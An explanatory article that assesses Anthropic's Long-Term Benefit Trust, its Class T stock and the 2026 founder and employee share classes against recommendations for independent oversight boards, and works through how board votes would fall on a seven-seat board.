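# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust measured against recommendations for board independence

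## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of outside trustees with the power to elect most of the directors of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. Seven people founded Anthropic in 2021. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that its shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion. The Trust has places for five trustees, who do not sit on Anthropic's board or manage its business. Anthropic intends them to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust's power comes from Class T shares, which allow their holder to elect and remove certain directors.

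Anthropic (2026) called the Trust "an independent body" when it announced a new trustee in January 2026. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, had been more careful in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (October 2023), where they wrote of "a degree of independence" for the trustees alongside a close working relationship with the company. How independent the trustees are depends on the Trust's rules, which Anthropic has changed more than once, so a statement about the Trust that was right in 2023 may be wrong now.

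### Who directors answer to

In an ordinary American company, stockholders elect a board of directors, the board chooses and supervises the chief executive, and the chief executive hires and manages everyone else. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a post Anthropic published in September 2023, describes what ties these directors to stockholders. Only stockholders can elect directors, vote them out, or sue them for breaching their legal duties. Companies also often pay directors partly in shares, so directors gain when the share price rises. Lawyers have long argued over whether directors may put the interests of customers or the public ahead of stockholders' returns. The post doesn't take a side in that debate, but argues that directors have incentives to favor stockholders either way.

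The Trust changes how directors are elected but leaves the rest of the chain of authority unchanged. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* pointed out that the 2026 prospectus describes no direct power for the Trust to dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. Under the powers described, the trustees also could not halt a release themselves if they came to believe that Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model. They could remove the Class T directors who supported the release, elect replacements, and hope that the new majority would stop it or change the management. This would take time, and the new directors would have to use their own judgment.

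### What a public benefit corporation adds

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a type of for-profit company under Delaware law. Its directors weigh stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. For Anthropic, that benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity gains from it over the long term.

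Anthropic has described the legal effect as both a permission and a duty. The 2023 post says the law "expressly permits" directors to balance these interests. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public, says the company is "required to balance" them. The descriptions are compatible. Directors must balance the interests, but neither document specifies how much a year of delay should count against a given reduction in risk. This balancing could cost investors money. According to NDTV Profit's summary, the prospectus warns that Anthropic might delay or abandon commercial opportunities in pursuit of its public purpose.

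The PBC form does not give the public a vote. If investors elect every director of a PBC, those directors may lawfully put safety ahead of profit, but investors still decide whether they keep their seats. Anthropic made this criticism in 2023, writing that the form does not make directors "directly accountable to other stakeholders". The company created the Trust to address this problem.

The directors' duty to the public is a separate protection from the Trust and could outlast it. According to a Reuters report in The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions if the Class T stock passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission. That would offer some protection, though perhaps not much, because a stockholder with other aims would decide whether those directors stayed on the board.

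### The problem the designers said they were solving

Anthropic's case for the Trust rests on externalities, which are harms or benefits that a transaction brings to people who never agreed to it. Factory pollution is the standard example of a harm, and research that helps a whole industry is an example of a benefit. Many customers, workers and suppliers can bargain for terms that reflect how their dealings with a company affect them, but the general public has no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. Anthropic argues that the larger the externalities are, the worse the usual arrangement serves people outside the company.

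Anthropic claims that AI may produce externalities on an unprecedented scale, including national security risks, economic disruption and threats to humanity as a whole, along with enormous benefits to health and safety. Laws and social norms restrain other industries whose activities affect the public, but Anthropic believed they had not caught up with AI, so it changed its own governance.

Anthropic intended the Trust for cases where public benefit and commercial success conflict, and did not expect the trustees to be busy with ordinary business. In its 2023 post, it wrote that the two usually align, because safety research depends on building leading models and leading models depend on revenue. Its example of the Trust's role was making sure that the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks, or to protect them against theft by nation states, when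 the alternative is to be first to market.

This is a good argument for not leaving the whole board to investors, but a weaker one for the Trust as the alternative. The public elects neither the trustees nor the directors, and Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees. The trustees represent the public only to the extent that the Trust's stated purpose binds them and their own judgment is sound, so the detailed rules on appointment, removal and information matter more than the theory.

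This account also comes from people who worked on the project. Morley, a professor at Yale Law School, and Berger and Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, disclose that they served as Anthropic's outside counsel in designing and drafting the Trust. Their article is the best description of how the 2023 structure was supposed to work, but it is not an independent assessment of whether it would. Anthropic's post thanks the three by name, along with Noah Feldman and Seth Berman of Harvard Law School and Ethical Compass Advisors, for helping to design the structure and test it for weaknesses. Wilson Sonsini lawyers are also listed on the cover of the 2026 S-1.

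In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper comparing Anthropic with OpenAI, its main rival. Both companies pair a PBC with a separate body that is supposed to guard the mission. The paper judged Anthropic's version the better model, but not one that resolved the underlying tension. According to Fortune, a key difference is that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors can undo the arrangement.

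Anthropic called the Trust an experiment and said it was not yet ready to hold it out as an example to others. The designers wanted a structure that would be hard to dismantle under pressure, but they also expected to have made mistakes. As a compromise, they let the trustees agree changes with the board or the stockholders, and added a "failsafe" that allows stockholders to change the Trust without the trustees' consent by a large enough vote.

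### Class T stock and the purpose trust

Anthropic first planned the Trust as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in its 2021 Series A investment documents. The committee was not due to elect its first director until 2023, and the company used the time before then to rework the legal structure and look for suitable people.

When its Series C funding round closed in 2023, Anthropic amended its charter to create Class T stock, which it issued only to the Trust. The stock gave the Trust the right to elect a growing number of directors, starting with one of five and eventually reaching a majority. It also entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain major corporate actions. The same amendments gave Series C and later investors a director of their own. Anthropic argued that a gradual start left room to correct an untested design. It also argued that a company works best with few parties to consult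 when it is young, and that its effects on society grow as it matures.

In 2023, Anthropic called the Trust "a different kind of stockholder". Morley and colleagues described the financial claim of its Class T stock that year as very small, and according to the 2026 S-1, the stock has no economic rights. It also generally carries no vote on the matters that go to other stockholders. In effect, Anthropic separated the power to choose directors from ownership of the company and gave most of that power to a holder with no money at stake.

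The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust, an unusual type allowed by section 3556 of title 12 of the Delaware Code. In a typical trust, trustees look after property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust has no such beneficiaries, and its trustees manage the property to achieve a stated aim. The Long-Term Benefit Trust's aim mirrors Anthropic's own. Its trustees must use their powers so that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with regard for the people its conduct affects. Besides its five voting trustees, the Trust has an administrative trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow powers serve to keep the Trust under Delaware law and in Delaware's courts.

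A trust without beneficiaries needs someone else who can hold the trustees to its terms. Morley and colleagues write that the Trust Agreement gives this right to Anthropic and to groups of its stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. They do not mention members of the public having it. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a mid-2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch, initially treated this as an easy way to subvert the Trust. In comments on a copy posted elsewhere, the blogger later wrote that, according to an independent person, the clause is normal in Delaware and matters only if the Trust breaks its own rules. The blogger added that this was unverified.

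The milder reading seems more likely, since enforcing a trust means holding trustees to its terms, not rewriting them. But under the Trust's terms, trustees are supposed to see that Anthropic balances profit and safety "responsibly", and people can litigate over what that word means. Anthropic, which the Trust oversees, and its investors have the clearest right to bring such a case.

### The charter, the Trust Agreement and what the public can read

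Two documents set out most of the Trust's powers and rules. Anthropic's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, creates the share classes and fixes what each can vote on, and so gives the Class T stock its power over board seats. The Trust Agreement governs who the trustees are and how they may use the stock they hold.

A charter could give Class T stock very strong rights while the Trust Agreement left the trustees who vote that stock easy to replace or constrain, and someone who read only the charter would not notice. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reached a similar conclusion in 2024. It reported no major problems in the charter, while disclaiming the expertise to spot a well-hidden one, and said that most of the stockholders' power over the Trust probably came from the Trust Agreement, which outsiders could not see. Morley and colleagues say that the charter, the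 Trust Agreement and the other key contracts share a single set of amendment procedures. That should make it harder to weaken one document by changing another, although confirming this would require reading the documents.

| Document | What it covers | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | Share classes, voting rights, board seats, public benefit purpose | Public; the State of Delaware supplies current and past versions |
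| Trust Agreement | Selection and duties of trustees, and who can enforce the Trust | Not public in mid-2024; filing with the S-1 unconfirmed |
| Agreement on information and resources | What the trustees can request from Anthropic | Summary in Morley and colleagues; publication of the text unconfirmed |
| S-1 and its amendments | Anthropic's description of its governance for investors | Public, through the Securities and Exchange Commission |

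Before the AI Lab Watch author obtained the charter, outsiders had very little information about the Trust. An earlier post by the same author, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, counted three public sources: Anthropic's announcement, the article by Morley and colleagues, and a piece in the news outlet Vox. The charter added many details, including the size of the stockholder votes needed to change the Trust's rights. But it relied on another contract, the Voting Agreement, to define "Founders" in those voting rules.

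Anthropic's stock market listing brought it under US securities rules that require a company going public to attach its charter and certain contracts to its registration statement, the S-1, as exhibits. Whether Anthropic attached the Trust Agreement is unconfirmed. Until that is settled, statements about the agreement's terms are best treated as resting on the 2023 summary by the lawyers who drafted it. The S-1 deserves more weight than Anthropic's blog posts, because a company can be liable to investors for misleading statements in it, but it too only describes the charter.

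### How the rules have changed

- 2021: The Series A investment documents provide for the Long-Term Benefit Committee.
- 2023: Anthropic amends its charter at the close of the Series C round and creates the Class T stock, which at first elects one of five directors.
- Mid-2024: The charter then in force gives the Trust a majority of the board from a "Final Phase-In Date". That date is the earlier of 24 May 2027 and eight months after the board determines that Anthropic has raised $6 billion, which *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* places in November 2024. The stockholder vote needed to override the Trust rises a year later.
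- Between mid-2024 and November 2026: The board grows from five seats to seven, and the Trust's share becomes four, by the count in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).
- 26 October 2026: Anthropic files its S-1. The Trust keeps the right to elect a majority of the board. A new Class F share gives the co-founders' company, Founder LLC, 50.1% of the vote on general stockholder matters, and a new Class E stock gives other employees a vote on limited matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting founders and employees together overrule the Trust.
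- 2 November 2026: Anthropic files an amended S-1. The revised prospectus, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports it, has the Trust holding a single Class T share.
- 18 and 19 November 2026: Anthropic prices its shares at $83 and trading begins the next day. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a secondhand account of the final prospectus, describes the same division of power between Class T and Class F. The binding text is the charter that Anthropic adopted for the offering, and any later amendment to it.

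## What do recommendations for independent oversight boards ask for?

No established standard covers a body like the Trust, which chooses most of the people who supervise Anthropic but does not manage or advise the company. The nearest guidance comes from research on AI ethics boards, the rules for directors of listed companies, and recent proposals for outside supervision of AI developers. It concerns other kinds of bodies, so it needs some adapting before anyone can hold the Trust to it.

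### Ethics boards at AI companies

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how an AI company could set up a body to promote ethical behavior, and how the body's design would affect its ability to reduce risks from AI. The paper concentrates on threats to the lives and physical safety of large numbers of people. It came out in April 2023, about five months before Anthropic announced the Trust, so it doesn't evaluate the Trust.

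Schuett and colleagues break the design into five choices, then list and discuss options for each. Only some of these discussions end in a recommendation, so they don't necessarily endorse every feature the paper describes.

| Design choice | What they favor | What they only list |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities | No single role, though they call extra scrutiny of model releases desirable | Advising directors, supporting risk assessments, reviewing risk management, interpreting ethics principles, hearing whistleblowers |
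| Legal structure | No outright choice, though they consider external bodies more independent | A separate legal entity with a contract, or a team or committee inside the company |
| Membership | A formation committee for the first members; later appointments by the board itself; strict limits on removal; technical, ethical and legal expertise | Term limits, full-time or part-time work, levels of pay |
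| Decision-making | Binding decisions, as likely to be more effective | Voting rules, frequency of meetings, a right for the company to override |
| Resources | Indirect funding; several sources of information, checked against each other | Company or philanthropic money, outside firms, academic partnerships |

The Trust's main power is to appoint company directors. Schuett and colleagues mention this power only in their paper's suggestions for further research, as something a company could grant to an ethics board.

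They also describe boards that failed. A poor choice of first members drew protests and helped lead Google to close its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council a week after announcing it. In 2022, Axon, the maker of Taser weapons, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board. The board had no means of stopping the announcement, and nine of its eleven members resigned afterward.

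The only ethics board they found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a purpose trust, the same legal form as the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But Meta also appoints the trustees, so the legal form alone doesn't determine who controls such a body.

The cases are few, and Schuett and colleagues have no data on whether one design reduced risk more than another. They base their recommendations on careful reasoning about incentives and stress that most design choices depend on context.

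### Independent of whom?

Corporate rules define independence more precisely, but mostly as independence from management. Nasdaq requires most of its listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, but exempts those controlled by a single holder or group. Under its Rule 5605, directors are not independent if they are executives or employees, or if the board believes they have a relationship that would interfere with independent judgment.

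Under the rule, a director also automatically fails the test if the company employed them within the past three years or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve-month period within those years, not counting fees for board service and a few other exceptions. Similar limits cover close relatives and large business dealings.

Under the Nasdaq test, owning shares does not by itself disqualify a director, so a partner in a venture capital fund with a large stake in the company can count as independent. This makes sense for protecting stockholders from managers, since a large stockholder has good reason to watch managers closely. But the Trust was meant to protect the public from stockholders' pursuit of profit, and the test is much less helpful for that purpose.

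The federal standard for audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts, is stricter. *Listing standards relating to audit committees* (eCFR, as in force in June 2026) bars members from taking consulting or advisory fees from the company, even indirectly through a spouse or a law firm in which they are partners. It also bars them from being "affiliated" with the company, which excludes people who control it through votes, contracts or other means. Under a safe harbor, a person who is not an executive officer and owns no more than 10% of any class of voting shares does not count as controlling the company. A newly listed company has up to a year to make the whole committee comply.

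International guidance deals more directly with powerful owners. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), which governments revised in 2023, is a non-binding standard for lawmakers and companies, usually called the G20/OECD Principles. It starts with independence from management and adds that some directors may also need to be independent of a controlling or substantial shareholder. It calls for "stringent tests" of the board's objectivity wherever one party has a special position of influence.

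These sources raise three questions about any overseer at Anthropic: whether they are independent of investors, of management, and of the founders. Someone can be independent of one group but not another. A professor who owns no shares is not independent of management if the chief executive chose them and can remove them, and a venture capitalist who has never worked for the company may still not be independent of investors. The founders need a separate question because a founder can give up an executive job and still hold part of a decisive vote, such as the one attached to Anthropic's Class F share.

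Anthropic intends trustees to have no financial interest in the company, which mainly concerns their independence from investors. A trustee without shares could still owe their seat to the founders or depend on managers for all their information about the company.

Independence also requires more than an absence of ties. The OECD recommends pairing rules that list disqualifying relationships with examples of qualities that make independent judgment more likely. A trustee could pass every financial test and still lack the confidence or knowledge to disagree with Anthropic's leaders.

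### Recent proposals for AI developers

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve AI developers on their published policies for managing severe risks. It gave separate marks for a risk committee within the board of directors and for an oversight body outside it. Anthropic was the only developer with a clear outside body, and ten of the twelve scored zero on that measure. Anthropic scored 25% on board-level risk oversight because it had no designated risk committee, while OpenAI scored 90%.

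The two scores show why a body outside the board cannot replace good oversight within it. An outside body can choose capable directors, but those directors still need a way to examine risks and challenge the chief executive. The scores are weak evidence of how the arrangements work in practice, because they are based on the companies' own policy documents.

A more demanding proposal, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026), calls for an independent supervisor inside each leading AI company, with the same access as an employee. The supervisor could stop certain actions, such as starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting AI agents operate outside a closed test environment. Companies would pay into a shared fund so that no company directly paid the people scrutinizing it. Disputes would go first to a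 named senior person, then to the company's board, and finally to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each step.

Rosenbacke and colleagues base their model on bank supervision, where officials can ask questions, then issue warnings, then give orders. They contrast this with Anthropic's September 2026 plan to place outside evaluators within the company. In their view, the plan gives evaluators access but not independent funding or the authority to stop anything.

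The recommendations also call for evidence that a power works in practice. A company should show that someone has used its stop authority or tested it under independent observation, or else admit that neither has happened. The cautionary example is Credit Suisse, the Swiss bank that collapsed in 2023 although its regulator had broad powers and had raised concerns for years. Similarly, the trustees' right under Anthropic's charter to replace directors may have little effect if everyone expects them never to use it.

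The proposal has not been tested, and its authors acknowledge that governance theory does not establish that their measures would work. Three of the four disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend. The proposal is useful as a benchmark because its questions are precise, particularly its check on independence: "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension".

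### Six tests for the Trust

Together, these sources support six tests for a body that elects directors: binding power, selection, removal protection, expertise, information and resources, and resistance to override. None of them sets out a complete standard for such a body.

An ethics board's decisions are binding when the company is legally required to follow them. Schuett and colleagues expect binding boards to reduce risk more than advisory ones, although a company that breaks its contract with the board may face only a claim for damages. The Trust acts through its choice of directors, so its power depends on how many directors the trustees can elect and remove, whether those directors form a majority, and whether the trustees can act when they choose. Minor procedural rules can undermine a board's power. A board may be unable to decide anything if its quorum is too high, or to respond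 to an emergency if only the company can call a special meeting.

The selection test is about who chooses the overseers. If the company fills each vacancy, it can gradually turn a critical board into a friendly one without dismissing anybody, which is why Schuett and colleagues favor letting a board choose its own later members. The OECD asks for a formal and transparent nomination process. In the US, the eCFR's *(Item 407) Corporate governance* supports this by requiring a listed company to state, for most new nominees on the ballot it sends to stockholders, whether a stockholder, an outside director, the chief executive, a search firm or someone else recommended them. The requirement does not cover the Trust's trustees, because they are not directors. For the Trust, the selection test applies to both the choice of trustees and the trustees' choice of directors. The choice of trustees matters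 more, because whoever controls it can influence every later election.

Protection from removal lets overseers make unwelcome decisions without losing their seats. Schuett and colleagues say that removing a member should take a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that a member's substantive decisions should never be grounds for removal. Short terms can weaken this protection if the company decides who gets another one. For the Trust, the recommendation applies to the trustees, not to the directors they elect. The trustees influence Class T directors through their power to replace them for bad decisions, so protecting those directors from the trustees would defeat the purpose of the arrangement.

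Overseers also need enough expertise to recognize a problem. Schuett and colleagues expect most ethics boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal knowledge. For comparison, a US company must disclose whether its audit committee includes a financial expert, and either name that person or explain why it has none. The federal rule does not require the company to have one, though Nasdaq separately requires at least one financially sophisticated member. A financial expert must have five attributes, including an understanding of accounting standards and financial statements, but the definition is broad enough that investment bankers and venture capitalists may qualify, according to *Audit Committee Financial Expert Casts a Wide Net*, a note by the American law firm Perkins Coie.

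Neither rule requires anyone to understand AI. Trustees may need less technical skill than people who approve individual models, but they have to pick directors who can judge dangerous capabilities and assess whether those directors are doing the job. A Trust with no technical member would depend on somebody else's opinion for both. The test is therefore which trustee has relevant technical experience, and what it is.

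The test of information and resources covers an overseer's dependence on the company for facts and money. A company can withhold information, delay it, or bury it in a long document, so Schuett and colleagues advise boards to combine several sources and cross-check anything important. They also warn that funding a board directly gives the company leverage over it. By law, audit committees can hire their own lawyers and advisers, the company must provide the funding that the committee considers appropriate, and employees must have a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. The Trust needs to learn that directors are failing while replacing them can still make a difference, which does not require every test result for every model. Information that reaches the trustees only through management or those same directors may come too late, so enforceable rights matter more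 than briefings that Anthropic could stop giving.

Resistance to override is the hardest of the six to judge, because an override can target a decision or the body itself. Schuett and colleagues say that an agreement with a binding board must specify whether and when the company can overrule it. One option they mention is to let the company's directors overrule it with the same voting majority that the ethics board achieved. Senior managers can also disband an internal board whenever they like. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a company facing a costly stop order could withdraw from its contract, restructure, or move the work to another jurisdiction. They recommend publishing a map of who can override whom, and recording the name and the reasons each time someone does. For the Trust, the test covers any vote or transaction that could cancel the trustees' choice of directors, reduce their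 share of the board, or rewrite the Trust's rules. The result depends on who would have to agree, how large the vote must be, and whether the trustees could refuse.

### The case against insulation

All six tests favor a strong, well-protected body. A serious objection is that rules that protect a conscientious trustee also protect a careless or misguided one. If trustees choose their own successors, nobody can remove them for their decisions, and no vote can override them, five people could control most of the board of a very large company without answering to anyone.

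The OECD argues that markets trust companies more, and companies raise money more easily, when directors and executives are accountable to shareholders. It also calls for protecting minority shareholders against whoever controls the board. By this reasoning, the Trust holds a special position of influence, and investors could reasonably ask for safeguards against it.

Researchers who favor strong oversight accept much of the objection. Schuett and colleagues write that an ethics board with substantial powers needs adequate oversight itself, and suggest that a central organization could supervise several such boards. Rosenbacke and colleagues doubt that the problem has a final solution, since each new supervisor also needs supervision. They propose fixed terms, declarations of interests, a waiting period before supervisors can work for the company, and published reasons for decisions, including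 decisions not to act.

The objection is strongest against protecting trustees from every kind of removal or override, and much weaker against protecting them from the people they oversee. Stockholders can hold trustees to account for lost profits, but they are poorly placed to do so for harm to the public, because they may gain from the decisions that cause it. Letting management remove a trustee for blocking a profitable plan creates this problem, but letting a court remove one for misconduct does not. On removal and override, the Trust should therefore be judged by who can act against the trustees and on what grounds, and should not score well simply for being hard to change.

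## How much of Anthropic's board does the Trust control?

According to the cover page of Anthropic's October 2026 S-1, the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the authorized board seats. One press account of the filings describes a weaker position, in which the Trust fills three of seven seats alone and needs a board committee's agreement to fill a fourth. The difference could decide who runs the company if the trustees and the founders fell out, though it hardly matters while they agree.

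### The 2023 plan

Under the original plan, the Trust would have the right to elect one of the board's five directors, then two, and finally three. Each step depended on how much time had passed and how much money Anthropic had raised. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust would elect a majority within four years regardless.

The charter in force in mid-2024 turned the last step into a formula. If *d* is the day on which the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, then:

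Start of the Trust's majority = the earlier of 24 May 2027 and (*d* + 8 months)

Fundraising could bring forward, but not delay, the date when other stockholders lost the right to choose most of the board. AI Lab Watch's estimate of November 2024 for that date implies that the board made its determination around March 2024, and that the Trust gained its right about two and a half years before the deadline.

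The formula counted the eight months from the board's determination, not from the day the money arrived, so the directors who stood to lose their majority had some influence over when the change took place. Nothing suggests that they used it to delay. The formula set only when the Trust could elect a majority, and the trustees still had to use that right.

Three directors were a majority when the board had five members, but a majority of the present board of seven is four. The S-1 cover states the Trust's entitlement as a proportion of the board, not a fixed number of directors. If the charter does the same, Anthropic cannot dilute the Trust by adding seats, as it could if the entitlement were fixed at three or four. A board of nine, for example, would need five Class T directors.

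The cover also refers to "authorized" members, which means seats, whether or not they are filled. If the Trust had the right to fill four of seven seats and left one of them empty, it would still have a majority of the authorized seats but would have chosen only three of the six voting directors.

### Who votes for which directors

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and no class votes for the whole board in ordinary elections. The table is based on the S-1 cover and Lichtenberg's (2026) account of the filing in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

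| Class | Main holders | Vote on Class T directors | Vote on the other directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Trust | Elects and removes them | None |
| F | The co-founders' Founder LLC | None | 50.1% |
| A | Public investors, and the founders as individuals | None | 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than co-founders | None in ordinary elections | None in ordinary elections |
| N | Business partners, including Amazon and Google | None | None, unless the law requires it |

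In September 2026, Anthropic exchanged every thousand Class T shares for one, which left the Trust with a single share. This did not reduce the Trust's power, because it owns the entire class. The trustees vote the share as a unit, so a minority of them cannot choose its own director.

The founders' position is stronger than the 50.1% figure suggests. Stockholders normally vote on each board seat separately, so a holder with just over half the votes wins every seat. The exception is cumulative voting, which lets stockholders cast all their votes for one candidate, but a Delaware company has it only if its charter provides for it. Without it, public investors could vote unanimously against the founders' candidates and still elect nobody. Lichtenberg quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally cannot affect the election of directors "regardless of how they vote".

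In practice, the founders can choose all of the directors outside the Trust's control. Press accounts often describe these directors, accurately, as elected by "other stockholders".

The founders also own ordinary Class A shares. Financial Express's figures from the amended prospectus add up to about 1.7 billion shares for the seven founders at the end of September 2026, including some stock options. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but they would not lose control by doing so. Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F vote.

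Class E, the employees' stock, appears to have no part in these elections, because Class F and Class A together hold 100% of the votes. Class E matters instead in votes to override the Trust.

Each continuing founder has one vote in Founder LLC. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a majority of the seven directs the Class F share, so four people can decide every election for the board seats the Trust does not control. If founders left until only three remained, and the same majority rule still applied, two could direct the share.

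If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote splits in the same proportions as the Class A vote. A candidate with 70% of the Class A vote would then also receive 70% of the Class F vote. Ordinary investors gain real influence over the board only when the founders disagree.

A commenter on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* suggested that the Trust might exist to free Anthropic's leaders from stockholders' claims rather than to restrain the leaders. The reply was that public benefit corporation law already lets them weigh other interests. The question matters more under the 2026 share structure, because investors can no longer replace the directors elected by the Trust or by the founders. Anthropic's managers are therefore protected from investors either way, and any remaining check on them depends on how firmly the Trust holds its board majority.

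### The seventh seat

Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* describes a board of seven directors. The Trust elects three, and other stockholders, among whom the founders have the deciding vote, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control.

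The Head Topics article is a weak source for such an important rule. Head Topics compiled it partly with AI from other outlets' reporting, and it gives the founders 51% of the vote, while the S-1 gives 50.1%. The Tech Portal reported on the first day of trading that the Class T share elects four of the seven directors, and it mentioned no condition.

The two accounts can both be right. A majority of seven is at least four, so on a board of that size Anthropic must be counting the seventh director as a Class T director. The Tech Portal would then have reported the right number but left out the condition. The S-1 cover does not mention the committee's consent, although the word "generally" leaves room for an exception. The consent rule is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The charter Anthropic adopted for the offering contains the wording that settles it.

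If the rule exists, the Trust has less power than it was meant to have under the 2023 plan. It would have chosen three of five directors, with no sign that anyone else had to agree. Now it would choose three of seven by itself and share the choice of a fourth.

Anthropic's claim of a Trust-appointed board majority was already hard to check before the S-1. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had joined the board, and that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. R&D World's *Anthropic’s oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) found only three directors whom Anthropic had publicly attributed to the Trust, one short of a majority on a board of seven.

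The four remaining directors were Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Chris Liddell, and Anthropic had not specified which of them the Trust had appointed. Dario and Daniela Amodei run the company. If the Trust's fourth appointee was one of those two, its majority was not independent of management, because it depended on the vote of an executive whom the board is supposed to supervise.

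### How the votes would fall

Under Delaware's default rules, a board can act when directors holding a majority of its seats attend a meeting and a majority of those present vote in favor. With six or seven directors present, a proposal needs four votes. The table lists votes in favor first and assumes that the Head Topics account is correct and that the three directors in each group vote together.

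| Proposal | Seventh seat empty | Seventh director joins the Trust's three | Seventh director joins the founders' three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss the chief executive, with the Trust's three in favor | 3–3: he stays | 4–3: he goes | 3–4: he stays |
| Delay a release that management can approve itself, with the Trust's three in favor | 3–3: the release goes ahead | 4–3: the release waits | 3–4: the release goes ahead |
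| Buy another company, with the Trust's three against | 3–3: the purchase fails | 3–4: the purchase fails | 4–3: the purchase goes ahead |

A tied vote defeats the proposal, so the three Class T directors could block a merger or any other action that needs the board's permission by producing a tie. They could not stop a model release, which Anthropic's managers can make without permission, or remove the chief executive, because both would require a majority vote. Those are the cases in which a safety-minded overseer would most want a majority.

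The Trust's influence therefore depends heavily on which decisions need board approval. If Anthropic's rules required the directors to approve every release of a highly capable model, a 3–3 vote would stop the release, but if the managers only have to inform the board, an evenly split board couldn't stop it. A rule requiring board approval could help the Trust almost as much as another director would.

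The seventh director also has as much influence as the combined vote of either group of three. Decisions need four votes, so with groups of three, three and one, no group can win alone and any two can win together. If the Trust could freely fill all four seats and its directors voted together, the other three directors would never affect the outcome.

Under the default rule, a seven-seat board needs at least four directors present to hold a meeting. Four Class T directors could therefore meet and act even if all their colleagues stayed away. If there were only three, the other directors could prevent a vote by not attending, although directors who did this to protect themselves would invite a lawsuit.

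Real boards rarely divide so neatly. Directors persuade one another, and most decisions never come to a contested vote. But directors know how a contested vote would end, and this affects what they ask for and how readily they compromise. A chief executive who can count on at least a tie, for example, has less reason to give way.

### The committee that must consent

A nominating committee is a group of directors who propose candidates for the board. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for electing directors. Controlled companies may also do without an independent pay committee, but they still need an independent audit committee.

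According to a Reuters report published by KSL, the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic is using the controlled-company exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the nominating committee. She is the company's president, the chairperson of its board, a member of Founder LLC and the chief executive's sister.

The Trust is supposed to be independent of management, yet its voting power allows Anthropic to place a senior manager on a committee that, if Head Topics is right, can reject the Trust's most important nominee. Nasdaq's exemption did not require this, and Anthropic could have filled the committee with independent directors, as most listed companies must.

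How the founders would control the committee is less clear. One seat does not give Daniela Amodei control unless the committee is very small or has special voting rules. A Delaware board also normally appoints its own committees, so four directors could change the membership, but the Trust would need the committee's consent to obtain its fourth director. A seventh director who sided with the Trust after taking the seat could supply the fourth vote to change the committee, unless the charter or bylaws reserve committee places for the founders.

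There is a reasonable case for choosing the seventh director jointly. Start-ups often give founders and investors equal numbers of seats and have them agree on one more director, so that neither side can take over the board by itself. The trustees could be wrong, and a director acceptable to both sides would be a check on them. If the committee must also consent to removal, the trustees could not dismiss this director just for voting against them.

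A stalemate, however, hurts the trustees more than the founders. If the committee rejects every nominee, the seat stays empty and the board can tie, while management keeps running Anthropic. The founders can wait for a candidate they like, but trustees worried about an imminent release need the seat filled quickly.

The protection against removal has a similar drawback. If the Trust could not remove a seventh director on its own, that director would be free to side with management on a decisive vote. That freedom suits a neutral tie-breaker, but it is hard to say the Trust controls such a director.

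### What a board majority could do

Unlike the trustees, the board can dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the company's strategy and approve its budget. Delaware law gives directors authority over a company's management, and they ordinarily choose the senior officers and can replace them. Four directors who had lost confidence in Amodei could dismiss him, order a change in release policy, or require their approval for certain decisions.

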